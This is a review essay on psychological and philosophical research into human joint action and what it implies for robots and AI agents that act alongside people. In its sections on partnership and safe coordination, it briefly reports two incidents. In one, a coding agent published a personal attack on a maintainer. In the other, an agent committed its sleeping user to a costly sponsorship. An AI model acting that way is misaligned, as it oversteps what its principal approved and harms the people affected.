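# Human Joint Action Research and AI Assistants That Act Alongside People

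## What joint action is, and why AI assistants now face its problems

Psychologists and philosophers use the term "joint action" for things people do together, such as carrying a sofa down a staircase, playing a piano duet or passing a ball. Cognitive psychologists long studied people one at a time, assuming that an account of individual minds would also explain pairs. In *Joint action* (2006), Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich challenged that assumption and offered a working definition that researchers still quote. They defined joint action as "any form of social interaction whereby two or more individuals coordinate ..." across time and space to change something around them. They proposed that it depends on the ability to share representations, to predict actions, and to combine the predicted effects of one's own actions with those of a partner's. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs need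 all three abilities, because they must have the same destination in mind, anticipate each other's next step, and have some idea how the sofa will move when they both push.

Vesper, Abramova and colleagues (2017), in *Joint Action*, use the example of two people carrying a sofa to illustrate nearly every mechanism they review. The carriers exchange a look to check that both have noticed a dog in the way. Each feels through the frame which way the other is pushing. At a door, whoever is nearer opens it while the other briefly takes more of the weight.

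Butterfill (2017), in *Coordinating Joint Action*, finds the 2006 definition too narrow. He objects that it leaves unclear which interactions count as social, and that it seems to require the individuals themselves to coordinate their actions, perhaps even for the purpose of bringing about the change. He would count any event "grounded by two or more agents' actions", which includes two people swinging their arms in time and, if fish are agents, the movements of a shoal. Others find the definition too loose. *Addressing joint action challenges in HRI* (Belhassein, Fernández-Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports that several researchers deny that two people walking side by side act jointly unless they also share goals and intentions. When one partner is a machine, this stricter reading would settle in advance a question that should stay open. It is more useful to keep the definition broad (two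 or more agents coordinating their actions in space and time to change something in the environment) and to treat the joint goal, the outcome at which the partners' actions together aim, as a separate ingredient.

### Planned and emergent coordination

*Psychological Research on Joint Action* (Knoblich, Butterfill and Sebanz, 2011) distinguishes planned from emergent coordination. In planned coordination, each agent represents the outcome the partners want and the agent's own part in it, and these representations drive the behaviour. Two people carrying a sofa coordinate in this way when they decide to stand it on its end at the landing. In emergent coordination, people act alike because the same cues set off the same responses in each of them, as when the carriers' footsteps fall into one rhythm. They need no joint plan and may not know that they are coordinating.

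People find it hard not to fall into a common rhythm when they see each other move. In a 1997 experiment that Knoblich and colleagues describe, Schmidt and O'Brien sat two people side by side, each swinging a hand-held pendulum at a comfortable speed. For the first half of a trial, both looked straight ahead and could not see each other. For the second half, they watched the other person's pendulum and tried to keep their own tempo, but could not. The timing of their movements became more closely correlated, and the pendulums swung exactly together, or exactly opposite, much more often than before. Another team found the same effect in people sitting in rocking chairs, even when the chairs had different natural frequencies, which made it harder to stay in time.

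Psychologists call this process entrainment, and it is only one source of emergent coordination. Two strangers who see the same bus arrive will both step towards the kerb, because the bus offers both the same opportunity. People who watch an action can also imitate it, or predict its course with the motor system they would use to perform it. The boundary between emergent and planned coordination is not clear-cut. Knoblich and colleagues classed representations of a partner's task as part of planned coordination. Six years later, Butterfill classed co-representation (representing a partner's task in a way that affects one's own performance) as emergent, since it seems able to occur without the partners having a collective goal.

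Emergent coordination works between people because they have similar bodies and senses and respond to the same cues. A wheeled robot has little of this in common with people, and a program that edits files has none, so their designers must either deliberately build in the coordination that people get from being similar or find a way to do without it.

### The minimal architecture

Before 2010, accounts of joint action mostly fell into two camps. One explained it through language, commitments, and beliefs about other people's intentions, but this did little to explain how two pianists strike a chord together. The other explained it through direct links between perception and movement, with no representations at all, but planning was hard to explain this way. In *A Minimal Architecture for Joint Action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) tried to fill the gap by asking how little a person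 needs to represent mentally to act with somebody else.

Vesper and colleagues begin their answer with a woman lifting one handle of a two-handled picnic basket. She represents the goal, getting the basket into the car boot, and her own task, raising her handle. She also realises that her task alone will not achieve the goal. They write this as ME + X, where X is "either another agent or some other force". In the simplest cases, she does not need to represent what X has to do or think of X as having intentions.

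Chimpanzees provide some evidence that this much can be enough. Melis, Hare and Tomasello gave them a shelf of food that moved within reach only if two animals pulled the two ends of a rope at about the same time. The chimpanzees succeeded, and they chose the better of the available partners. Vesper and colleagues point out that an animal could succeed by waiting until the rope went tight. This is only a possible reading, since nobody has ruled out that the chimpanzees represented each other's task.

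Two processes, monitoring and prediction, operate on these representations. Monitoring means checking how far a task or goal is being achieved. People need not monitor everything. Two expert pianists may listen only to the music as a whole, while a teacher playing with a pupil will also follow the pupil's part. Prediction means anticipating what will happen next, and especially when. Vesper and colleagues attribute it to motor simulation, in which the internal models a person uses to control their own movements also predict another person's.

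The last component is the coordination smoother, which is anything that reliably makes coordination simpler. People who have to press keys at the same moment speed up, because faster responses vary less and so are easier to match. Partners searching a scene can divide it between them. Objects help too, as when a basket's two handles show two people roughly where to stand. Another smoother is signalling, which means changing a useful movement so that a partner can read it more easily. Smoothers should matter most when a person knows little about the partner's task or how the partner will perform it, as is usual when working with an unfamiliar machine.

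### Bratman's interlocking intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman begins from plans. A person who intends to visit a sister in Boston next month has a partial plan, to be filled in later, and is under rational pressure to find the means, to avoid other plans that conflict with it, and not to reopen the matter without new information. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that acting together can grow out of this same capacity when the intentions of two people connect in the right way. Applied to the sofa, his five conditions are:

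1. Each intends that the two of them move the sofa.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention. (Bratman's own case is a shared trip to Boston, and this condition excludes a traveller who plans to get the other there by throwing them into the car trunk.)
3. Each intends that they do so through sub-plans that mesh and through responsiveness to each other.
4. Each person's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
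5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

The ordinary requirement to be consistent then explains most of why partners help each other. Suppose one carrier sees the other losing grip. The first carrier intends that *both* of them move the sofa, through the other's efforts as well, so the other's grip is a means to the first carrier's own end, and it would be irrational not to help. Strangers who weave past each other on a crowded pavement have no such reason to help. They respond to each other in complicated ways, but neither intends anything about what the two of them do together.

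*Joint Action* (Butterfill and Sebanz, 2011) sets out several rivals to Bratman's account. Some philosophers hold that shared intention is a special kind of attitude, or belongs to a plural subject; others think it arises from reasoning about what is best for the team, or consists in obligations between the partners. The minimal architecture is less of a rival, since Vesper and colleagues say they are not defining joint action. They also concede that their architecture makes no precise predictions about joint actions that involve long-term planning. They add that a piano duet depends on timing that the pianists' intentions do not explain, however deeply those intentions interlock.

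### Partner or tool

On the minimal architecture, a person can act with an AI much as they would with anyone else. When a person carries a sofa with a robot, the robot fills the place of X, the other contributor, though strictly a hoist would too. Unlike the hoist, the robot has the building blocks for doing its half of a joint action if it represents where the sofa is going and what its own end must do, registers that its own lifting will not be enough, and monitors and predicts. Such a robot is equipped to do a partner's job, but the architecture contains no definition that could settle whether it is a party to a joint action.

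Bratman's conditions look much more demanding. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses an earlier version of them to analyse who should pay when an AI agent causes harm, and concludes that such systems produce only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They adjust to feedback, break a goal into steps and keep track of context, and users respond by delegating more and checking less. But Yao treats the conditions as necessary for joint action, while Bratman claims only that they are sufficient. An AI that met all five would be a party to a shared activity, but Bratman's theory leaves open whether an AI that misses some of them could be. Yao's warning about users seems right either way.

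Strasser and Wilby took a middle position in *The AI-Stance* (2023), arguing that some interactions with machines are minimal and asymmetric joint actions, more than tool use but less than full partnership. The machine may be so expert in means that the human defers to it completely, but it does not choose or reconsider ends. This fits most present assistants, though means and ends can be hard to separate. In one of Yao's cases, from February 2026, an autonomous coding agent had broad instructions to find bugs, propose fixes and blog. According to the software maintainer who rejected its contribution, the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had not asked for the attack, which is hard to describe as a means to fixing bugs.

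People can treat someone as a tool and still act with them. Butterfill and Sebanz describe Brownell's proposal that small children coordinate with adults by treating the adult's action as a kind of "tool" that extends the child's own reach. Calling an AI assistant a tool therefore does not by itself settle whether people act jointly with it. For the assistant's designer, the more useful question is which parts of a partner's work the assistant has to do.

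### Function and mechanism

Bratman allows that different psychological mechanisms might play the role that his conditions play in his model, and says that the conditions specify that role. This separates a function from the mechanism that serves it in people. When a carrier uses motor simulation to anticipate a partner's next step, the function is to know where the partner will be a moment from now. A robot without legs cannot simulate a human stride with its own body, but it can forecast the stride with a partner model, a learned or built-in means of predicting what its partner will do.

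For each mechanism that psychologists have found in human pairs, an AI might need the mechanism itself, only its function, or neither. An agent that files a refund request may need neither falling into step nor its function, because the task has no rhythm to share. The mechanism itself might matter where people interpret a machine's behaviour using habits they formed with other people.

Copying human mechanisms has a mixed record in robotics, and a robot given one part of a mechanism may not get the benefit that people get from it. Belhassein and colleagues review findings that social skills can make an interaction worse. People expect more of a robot that behaves socially than it can deliver, and in one study participants found a robot's nodding head uncanny, but not when a hand gesture accompanied the nod. Belhassein and colleagues suspect that part of the problem comes from building such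 skills in isolation, and they recommend more attention to communication as a whole.

### The AI systems in question

Older chatbots posed few of these problems. A chatbot would draft an email, for example, and the user would read it and decide whether to send it. Yao contrasts this with an agent told to book the cheapest flight to a conference, which may compare airlines, enter payment details and complete the booking without further input. When a system acts while its user is also acting, or is asleep, the two have to coordinate. Three kinds of system now act in these ways.

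Robots in shared spaces have to move among people. Spencer, a service robot that Belhassein and colleagues describe, looks in the direction it is about to move so that people can keep out of its way.

In cooperative games, an AI agent and a person play on the same side. A common test is the cooking game Overcooked, in which players share a cramped kitchen and easily block each other. Developers often train such agents by self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself and learns whatever earns the pair a high score. Because the copies learn together, they can settle on arbitrary habits, such as always leaving plates on the left counter, that a newcomer will not know. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work well with a partner the agent never trained with. It is much harder than scoring well in self-play, and harder still when the partner is a person with their own conventions,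 which are habits that work only because everyone involved expects them.

The third kind is the software agent that acts in a user's accounts or files. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, became available to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Joint action here involves no physical coordination and very little timing. Its success depends almost entirely on whether the user and the agent agree about what the user has approved.

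### Safe coordination

Partners can complete a task and still leave one of them worse off. Coordination is safe when the partners do not physically collide, the agent does not act on a misread go-ahead, the human does not rely on the agent more than its past performance justifies, and the human can still correct or stop it. The last condition requires directability, the degree to which one partner can redirect, correct or stop the other during the task.

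Misreading a go-ahead can be expensive. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao's crucial question is whether the sponsorship was ever part of a plan that Heyneman and the agent shared, or only something the agent chose without consulting him. In Bratman's terms, the agent's sub-plan did not mesh with Heyneman's, whether or not the agent had any intentions.

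A rule that the agent must always ask would have prevented this, but Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that an assistant that asks about everything is of little use. In their example, an assistant organising someone's busy week may move a routine appointment on its own, but perhaps should not cancel an important meeting. They hold that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than as much user acceptance as possible, because a language-based agent can sound confident and warm regardless of its competence. Handing a decision back to the human does not always help, since the person may lack the context, time or expertise to decide well, and the action may already be under way by the time they answer.

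## Shared task representations: the joint goal and who does what

A shared task representation is one partner's representation of the joint goal and of who does what towards it, provided that it matches the other partner's closely enough for the two to coordinate. Two people clearing a table each have their own representation, and "shared" means only that the two agree on what they need to coordinate. One person may expect the plates to go in the sink and the other in the dishwasher, which causes no problem until somebody carries a plate into the kitchen. But both must be aiming to empty the table, and their parts must together cover all of it, with no corner that each expects the other to clear.

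### Three strengths

Researchers disagree about how much of the joint goal and division of roles each partner has to represent. *Acting in the We-Mode* (Marschner, 2025) sorts the proposals into minimal, parallel and relational structures.

In the minimal structure, which Vesper and colleagues call ME + X, a person represents the joint goal and their own part but leaves the partner's part unspecified. Marschner gives the example of colleagues clearing the kitchen table after lunch. Each takes their own dishes and checks only whether the table is empty yet.

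The parallel structure, ME + YOU, adds the partner's part as a separate sub-plan. A person can then predict what the partner will do, notice when the partner falls behind, and adjust.

The relational structure, RELATIONS(ME + YOU), encodes how the parts have to fit together. Marschner's example is two people balancing a tray of champagne glasses. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two ends, the plan is to keep *h*₁ − *h*₂ close to zero at every moment, whatever the heights are. If each carrier instead planned "my end goes up to chest height, and so does yours", both would be right about the final position but could still tip the glasses off on the way up. A relational plan doesn't have to specify who takes which part, so Marschner expects it to help partners swap roles halfway through.

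### What people represent when they act together

The joint goal affects how people learn a skill, even when they only have to perform their own part. In an experiment that Vesper and colleagues describe in their 2017 review, Loehr and Vesper (2016) taught piano novices simple melodies. The novices practised with an accompanist, so they heard a duet. When they played the melodies again, they made more errors if they heard only their own notes than if they heard the whole duet. This fits the minimal structure as well as the richer ones, since a novice can aim for the sound of the duet without representing which keys the accompanist presses.

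Other tasks are impossible without some knowledge of the partner's part. In *Are you ready to jump?* (2013), Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues asked pairs of people to hop forward side by side and land at the same moment. The two could neither see nor hear each other, but they knew beforehand how far each of them had to jump. Without knowing the partner's distance, a jumper could not have told when the other would land. Only the person with the shorter jump adjusted to the difference between the two distances, changing both the preparation and the jump itself. In a follow-up, *Our actions in my mind* (2014), people only imagined jumping beside an imagined partner. Marschner reads both studies as evidence that people use advance information about a partner's part to plan their own.

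*Distinct and content-specific neural representations of self- and other-produced actions* (2025), a brain-imaging study of duetting pianists, offers some support for the parallel structure. It concludes that the pianists represented their own right-hand part in one motor region and their partner's left-hand part in another. The paper, which is a new analysis of older scans, describes this as initial evidence.

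It is harder to show that people represent the relation between their contributions. Friebe, Sebanz and Knoblich (2026) designed a task to test this in *Representing relations between individual contributions*. Two people sat side by side, and each turned a black-and-white block left or right so that together the blocks made a target pattern. Before the pattern appeared, each person saw two cues. One was an equals sign if both had to turn their blocks the same way, an unequal sign if they had to turn them opposite ways, or a circle, which carried no information. The other cue showed the person's own part, the partner's part, or neither.

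Someone who knows that the parts differ and that the partner must turn left can work out that their own turn is to the right. Neither fact is enough alone. In the first experiment, with 24 people, the relation helped most in exactly this situation. Friebe and colleagues divided response time by the proportion of correct responses, so that a lower score is better:

| What people knew about the parts | Score without the relation | Score with the relation |
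|---|---|---|
| The partner's part | 596 ms | 486 ms |
| Neither part | 640 ms | 611 ms |

When people already knew their own part, learning the relation made no measurable difference. They seem to have used it only when it helped them work out what to do next. In a third experiment, the benefit appeared whichever cue came first.

In half the blocks of the second experiment, the cues about individual parts were wrong a quarter of the time. Knowing the relation still made people slightly faster (562 milliseconds, down from 580), but the extra benefit of combining it with the partner's part disappeared. Friebe and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into that inference when they cannot trust the information. If so, when an assistant announces its part and then often does something else, its user will lose one of the main benefits of planning together.

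Each of these experiments had only 24 participants, and Friebe and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 52 to detect medium-sized interactions reliably. A less social interpretation of the results is that people treat the unequal sign as an instruction to do the opposite of whatever the next picture shows. Friebe and colleagues answer that this cannot explain the gain when people knew neither part. But that gain might arise because the relation cue halves the number of possible patterns, from four to two, which could help someone working alone to recognise the pattern faster. A solo condition would help test this.

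People may more readily plan how their actions relate to each other when the timing is tight. Friebe and colleagues contrast their result with a 2019 study by Kourtis and colleagues, in which two people synchronised their movements to form a joint hand configuration. Knowing whether their hands would match helped those pairs even when they had information about their own movement.

Marschner, Dignath and Knoblich (2024), in *Me or we?*, tested whether people learn the relation between their own actions and their partner's. Thirty-six pairs first pressed keys at the same moment to produce high and low chords. They then responded to those chords under rules that could preserve or reverse each person's earlier key presses and, separately, the pair's earlier combination of keys. Only the change to the combination affected performance, but people did better when the combination was reversed, the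 opposite of what the learning theory predicted. Marschner and colleagues suggest that the earlier practice changed how people understood ambiguous instructions, but this explanation still needs to be tested separately. *Interpersonal predictive coding in piano duets* (2026), a review, accepts the experiment as support for joint-level representation but adds that it does not show the two individual representations merging.

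### When integrated plans pay

People tend to copy actions they see, which gets in the way when partners have to do different things. An integrated plan that relates both partners' actions should reduce the problem, because the partner's different movement is then part of the plan. Sacheli, Arcangeli and Paulesu (2018) found this pattern in *Evidence for a dyadic motor plan in joint action*. Participants took turns with a virtual partner, grasping or pressing a cube to sound a note. When the partner's notes were irrelevant, a physical mismatch between the two actions affected performance. When the two were playing one melody, the mismatch no longer mattered, and performance suffered only if the partner's actions produced the "wrong" notes.

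Two larger online experiments did not find the same benefit. Marschner, Knoblich and Dignath (2026), in *Do Individual and Joint Action Goals Modulate Imitative Response Tendencies?*, showed 192 people a virtual partner choosing the higher or lower of two playing cards. Participants then chose one of their own two cards. Some had an individual rule, to match or mismatch the partner's choice, while others had a joint goal, to complete a rising or falling sequence with the partner's card. The same cards were correct under both instructions. People who had to make the opposite kind of choice from their partner took an average of 1,156 milliseconds, against 1,008 for those who made the same kind, and the joint goal did not reliably shrink the gap. A second experiment, with 188 people and lines of different heights in place of cards, gave the same result, and people with the joint goal also made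 slightly more errors (4.7% against 3.4%).

Marschner and colleagues tentatively suggest that people form integrated plans only when these are useful. Participants could drop the sequence and think "pick the opposite", which was easier and worked just as well. Other explanations are possible, including that the artificial partner never adapted to the participants. The lack of a real partner cannot fully explain the result, since Sacheli and colleagues also used a virtual one. But their participants responded to a partner's grasps and presses, while Marschner's online participants saw only a red frame around a card.

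### Does an AI partner need a relational plan?

The case for giving every AI partner the strongest form of representation can be set out in four premises:

1. In a joint task, the right action for one partner depends on what the other does.
2. A partner can reliably choose the right action only if it represents that dependence.
3. Representing that dependence means having a relational plan.
4. AI assistants take part in joint tasks.

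This argument doesn't show that AI assistants always need relational plans, because its first premise is false in some cases. Suppose a person clears the left half of a table and a robot clears the right. The robot should clear its half whether the person is quick, slow or on the telephone. The minimal structure is enough here, as long as the two have already settled who takes which half. A detailed model of the person would add computation and new ways to go wrong.

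Next, the person and the robot have to lift the table. A robot that represents only the goal of raising the table and its own job of lifting one end may start before the person has a grip. Adding the person's part as a separate sub-plan does not fully solve the problem, because the robot could still lift at a different speed from the person. Success depends on the difference in height between the two ends, as with the champagne tray.

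Even in this case, the second premise is too strong. The robot could sense the tilt and correct it without representing the person, and the same controller would work if a hoist held the other end. The relation would be built into the controller's target, a level tabletop. But this kind of feedback begins only once the table moves, so the robot cannot use it to decide when to start lifting or who walks backwards through the door. For those decisions, the robot, like the jumpers who could not see each other, needs to know something about its partner's part in advance.

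The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that an assistant has to represent how the parts fit together when its action depends on its partner's and feedback would come too late to prevent harm. Whether it has to do this can change from one step to the next. *Acting Together* (Vesper and Sebanz, 2016) describes two people loading shopping into a car, who carry the light bags separately and the heavy ones together. Similarly, if a user books flights while an agent books the hotel, the dates must match, and an agent that knows only "book the hotel" will do well until the user changes the flight. The agent can fix the mismatch afterwards if the room has free cancellation, but it has to check the flight dates before booking a non-refundable room.

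### Shared plans in artificial agents

Long before most of these experiments, computer scientists were specifying what team members need to represent. Cohen and Levesque (1991) developed joint-intention theory in *Teamwork*, dealing mainly with the joint goal. Roughly, team members are jointly committed to a goal when they mutually believe that it is not yet achieved, that they all want it, and that each will keep pursuing it until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer worthwhile. A member who privately discovers that one of these last three conditions holds may stop working towards the goal, but must try to make the discovery common knowledge in the team.

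*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes what can happen without such a rule. In a military simulation, a scout helicopter flew ahead of its company and crashed into a hillside, and the other simulated pilots kept waiting indefinitely for its message. Each pilot's plan included a role for the scout, but the pilots had no general knowledge of what a team should do when a member can no longer perform its part. Tambe responded with a reusable model of teamwork that drew on joint-intention theory and SharedPlans theory.

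SharedPlans theory covers who does what in more detail. In the version presented in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996), a group with a complete plan agrees on a recipe for the task, and each step has a person or subgroup who intends to do it and is able to. The others need to believe this, but they do not need to know how the step works. The theory also allows for partial plans, in which the group has not yet chosen some of the methods or assigned some of the steps. A user and an assistant normally have a partial plan at the start of a task.

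Robotics researchers later tested shared plans with people. Shah, Wiken and colleagues (2011) built Chaski, a system that chooses and schedules a robot's actions within a plan shared with a person. It adapts to what the person does and is designed to keep the person from waiting. People assembled structures from building blocks with a robot running Chaski or with one that they commanded aloud, step by step. Chaski cut the human's idle time by 85%. Since the comparison robot acted only on orders, the result is better evidence for having a plan at all than for any particular kind of plan.

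Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, studied how a robot can adapt to people who prefer to divide or order the work differently. In their task, a person placed screws and a robot drilled them in. Some people like to place every screw first, while others want the robot to drill each one as soon as it is in position. During training, the person and a virtual robot repeatedly swapped roles. The robot learned the person's habits while playing its own role, and the person took over that role to demonstrate what they wanted the robot to do. A comparison group trained the robot by rewarding or punishing its choices, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Across 36 participants, those who had swapped roles later spent 71% more time moving at the same time as a real robot, and 41% less time idle, than the comparison group. The robot had no human-like motor representations,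 but its statistical model of one person's habits and preferences served the same function in a small task with few possible steps.

Recent software agents show the plan on screen, where both partners can change it. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2025) built Cocoa, in which a researcher and an AI agent write a plan together in a document, assign each step to one of them, and can revise later steps after seeing the results of earlier ones. In a laboratory study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a strong chat-based agent and no harder to use. The study compared whole interfaces, so it cannot isolate the effect of assigning steps.

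Microsoft's Magentic-UI works in a similar way for tasks on the web. The agent drafts a list of steps. The user can edit the list before approving it and can interrupt the agent while it works. In tests by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), the system solved 30% of a set of difficult assistant tasks alone and 52% with help from a simulated user. The simulated user was a language model with extra information about the tasks, so the gain shows how much a well-informed helper can add. These tests did not measure how well real people would use the plan.

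People who help plan a task do not always improve the plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card, in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether users took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary during execution. But users could also trust a flawed plan because it looked plausible. An editable plan gives users a chance to find a mismatch, but they can miss it if they skim the plan and click "approve".

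### The same goal, divided differently

Partners can agree on the goal and still disagree about how to divide the work. A person clearing a table with a robot may assume that each will clear one side. The robot, trained in kitchens where one worker takes plates and another takes glasses, may divide the work that way instead. If it takes the plates, both will reach for the plates on the person's side, and neither will clear the glasses on the other side.

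Even a relational plan can leave this problem unsolved. In the jumping study, both partners knew they had to land together, but one of them also had to adjust, and it was always the person with the shorter jump. Suppose a person with a shorter jump is paired with a robot, would naturally land 100 milliseconds before it, and delays by 100 milliseconds to compensate. If the robot also lands 100 milliseconds earlier, they are 100 milliseconds apart again, with the order reversed. They share a goal and know each other's distance, but they fail because both adjust.

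An agent could look for such a mismatch before acting by listing the plausible divisions of the work and the steps each would assign to it. It can begin with any step that every division assigns to it. If only some divisions assign it a step, doing that step risks duplicating the partner's work and leaving it risks a gap, so the agent should first get more evidence, perhaps just by watching. If two divisions seem equally likely, and the partner makes a first move that they would make 80% of the time under one and 20% under the other, the agent's confidence in the first rises from 50% to 80%. That is enough confidence for picking up a plate, but the agent should ask before making a payment.

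A list that names who will do each step exposes some of these disagreements, but a broad step can hide others. In the Davos sponsorship case, the user and the agent could both have accepted "agent: arrange a speaking slot" while disagreeing about whether arranging included agreeing to pay. The agent can reduce this risk by splitting steps until each costly or irreversible action is listed separately, with its own owner. It still needs evidence that the user has understood each of those entries as intended, which is the problem of grounding.

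## Co-representation: how people represent a partner's part

People who jump together or balance a tray together have good reason to think about each other's part. Psychologists have also asked whether people co-represent a partner's part even when they could ignore it, so that it affects their own performance. Much of the evidence comes from one laboratory task in which two people sit side by side and press buttons. Researchers have used this task for over twenty years and still disagree about what it measures.

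### The Simon task, alone and shared

J. R. Simon developed the original task in the 1960s for people working alone. *Trial-to-trial sequential dependencies in a social and non-social Simon task* (Liepelt, Wenke and colleagues, 2010) describes a version in which a person presses a left key for a square and a right key for a diamond. Each shape appears on the left or right of a screen. Its position doesn't affect which key is correct, but people respond faster when the shape is on the same side as the correct key. The usual explanation of this Simon effect is that a shape on the left makes people readier to respond on the left, a tendency they must first overcome if the correct key is on the right.

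The effect usually disappears when the person has only one key and must press it for a square and do nothing for a diamond. Without a second key for comparison, the person does not need to think of the key as being on the left or the right, so the shape's position has nothing to match or conflict with.

In *Representing others' actions* (2003), Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz gave the other key to a partner. Each person still used one key to respond to one kind of stimulus, but the effect returned. People responded more slowly when a stimulus appeared on their partner's side than on their own, which is called the joint Simon effect.

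Liepelt and colleagues had 24 students do all three versions. These are their average response times in milliseconds:

| What the person did | Shape on the key's side | Shape on the other side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used both keys, alone | 426 | 452 | 26 |
| Used one key, alone | 380 | 383 | 3 |
| Used one key, beside a partner | 345 | 354 | 9 |

The joint Simon effect is the 9 milliseconds in the bottom row. It shows that the partner matters only if it is larger than the 3 milliseconds in the row above, which was too small to distinguish from chance. People were also about 30 milliseconds faster overall when they had company, which is a separate effect.

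Sebanz and her colleagues found that the joint effect was similar in size to the ordinary one, and concluded that people represent their own and others' actions in a "functionally equivalent way". In the table, however, the joint effect is only about a third as large as the ordinary one. Liepelt and colleagues also found that part of the joint effect did not depend on a partner. After a trial in which the shape had appeared on the responder's own side, people showed an effect of 16 milliseconds when alone and 29 beside a partner. After a trial in which it had appeared on the other side, the effect reversed whether or not a partner was present, which is why the average effect for people working alone was close to zero. Liepelt and colleagues suggest that when people hold back a response, they briefly associate the shape's position on the screen with not responding. A partner seems to strengthen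 an effect that the one-key task already produces.

### The case for a social reading

On the social account, each person represents the partner's response alongside their own. If one partner has the left key, the other person's key becomes the right-hand one, and the position of the shape matters again. Supporters of this account disagree about whether people represent the partner's action, the rule the partner is following, or only the fact that somebody else may have to act next.

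Sebanz, Knoblich and Prinz (2003), in *Your Task is my Task*, tested whether the partner's rule makes a difference. Thirty-two people saw photographs of a hand that pointed left or right and wore a red or green ring. In one condition, each partner responded to a different ring colour. In another, one person still responded to colour, but the partner responded to the direction of the finger. The effect on the first person grew considerably when the partner had to press whenever the finger pointed at the partner, but not when the partner had to press whenever it pointed at the first person. A partner was present in both cases, so the partner's presence alone cannot explain the difference.

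People who responded to the direction of the finger were also slower when the ring had their partner's colour. This result is hard to explain by position alone, because a colour is not on the left or the right. Both people had to press on these trials, so the partner's movement might have been distracting. But people responded faster to pointing than to colour on average, so the partner would often have pressed too late to interfere. These results are probably the best evidence for the social account, although they come from groups of only eight or sixteen people.

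The relationship between partners can also matter. In *The joint Simon effect*, Dolk, Hommel and colleagues (2014) argue against a purely social explanation but report that the effect shrank or disappeared when people were in a bad mood, had an intimidating partner or were trying to beat their partner. In *Group Membership Affects Spontaneous Mental Representation*, McClung, Jentzsch and Reicher (2013) predicted that the effect would occur only between members of the same group, and concluded that people did not represent partners from the other group.

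Some of the most careful controls come from research on animals. *To Merge or not* (Miss, Santharuban and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which monkeys heard one of two sounds and had to pull the matching drawer. The sound came from either the same side as that drawer or the opposite side. When marmosets, capuchins and macaques had access to only one drawer, the sound's location affected their responses if a partner could pull the other drawer. It had no effect if they were alone, or if the partner sat in the same place but could not reach the other drawer.

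### Referential coding and the waving cat

The main rival to the social account is referential coding, which Dolk, Hommel and colleagues set out in *The (Not So) Social Simon Effect* (2013). It starts from the theory that people represent their own actions as they do any other event they perceive, by features such as location and sound. When something eye-catching happens nearby, a person has to distinguish their own action from that event. Location is an easy way to do so, and the person begins to treat their own key as "the one on the right". The position of the stimulus can then help or interfere, as in the two-key task. A human partner pressing a button is one such event, but on this account an object should produce the same effect.

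To test this, Dolk and colleagues sat 16 students at a table with one response key on the right. The students pressed it when they heard one of two sounds, which came from a loudspeaker on either side. In some blocks, a golden Japanese cat figure stood on the left, waving its arm and making a slight noise. The Simon effect was 19 milliseconds with the cat and 7 milliseconds without it, and the smaller effect was not statistically reliable. In further experiments, a ticking clock and a clicking metronome also produced the effect.

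Puffe, Dittrich and Klauer (2017), in *The influence of the Japanese waving cat on the joint spatial compatibility*, tested whether the cat's waving or its noise produced the effect. They divided 106 students among four versions of the cat, which waved and made a noise, only made a noise, only waved, or did neither. With sounds as stimuli, the effect appeared only when the cat was noisy. In a second experiment with visual stimuli, no version of the cat produced the effect. Lien, Pedersen and Proctor had already found the same difference between sounds and pictures. A noisy object may attract attention mainly when people are listening for other sounds.

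The cat result shows that a one-key Simon effect does not require a partner, so the effect alone cannot prove co-representation. People may still take a partner's task into account when they have one. When the stimuli are silent pictures, a human partner produces the joint effect, but the real cat did not.

Other evidence does favour a spatial explanation. Dolk and colleagues' review describes studies in which people first practised responding to stimuli on the opposite side. The practice reversed their joint Simon effect, whether they kept the same partner or got a new one. When partners swapped seats after practising, the normal effect returned. People carried over a relation between places, and their partner's identity seemed to make no difference.

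Even the findings about friendship and groups do not clearly favour the social account. Referential coding also predicts a larger effect when a partner seems similar to oneself, because the two people's actions should then be harder to tell apart. The accounts' predictions differ more clearly when researchers change the partner's rule but keep everything visible or audible the same.

### What the meta-analyses can settle

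*A four-level meta-analysis and review of the joint Simon effect* combines 274 measurements from 80 studies with 7,042 participants. The overall standardised effect is 0.60, rising to 0.72 for the 52 measurements that follow the original study's design. In an earlier meta-analysis of 39 papers, *A Meta-Analysis of the Joint Simon Effect* (2017), Karlinsky, Lohse and Lam found a much smaller effect of 0.26, which fell to 0.17 in the largest samples. They also found signs of publication bias, with too many small studies reporting positive results.

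A standardised effect size depends on what researchers divide by, so the rise from 0.26 to 0.60 does not mean that the effect has grown. Karlinsky and colleagues divided the difference in milliseconds by the spread in people's response times, which is large because some people are faster than others. The size of the Simon effect varies much less from person to person. In Liepelt and colleagues' experiment, its standard deviation was about 11 milliseconds, so an effect of 9 milliseconds comes to about 0.8. Dividing the same effect by a spread of 50 milliseconds in overall speed would give only 0.18.

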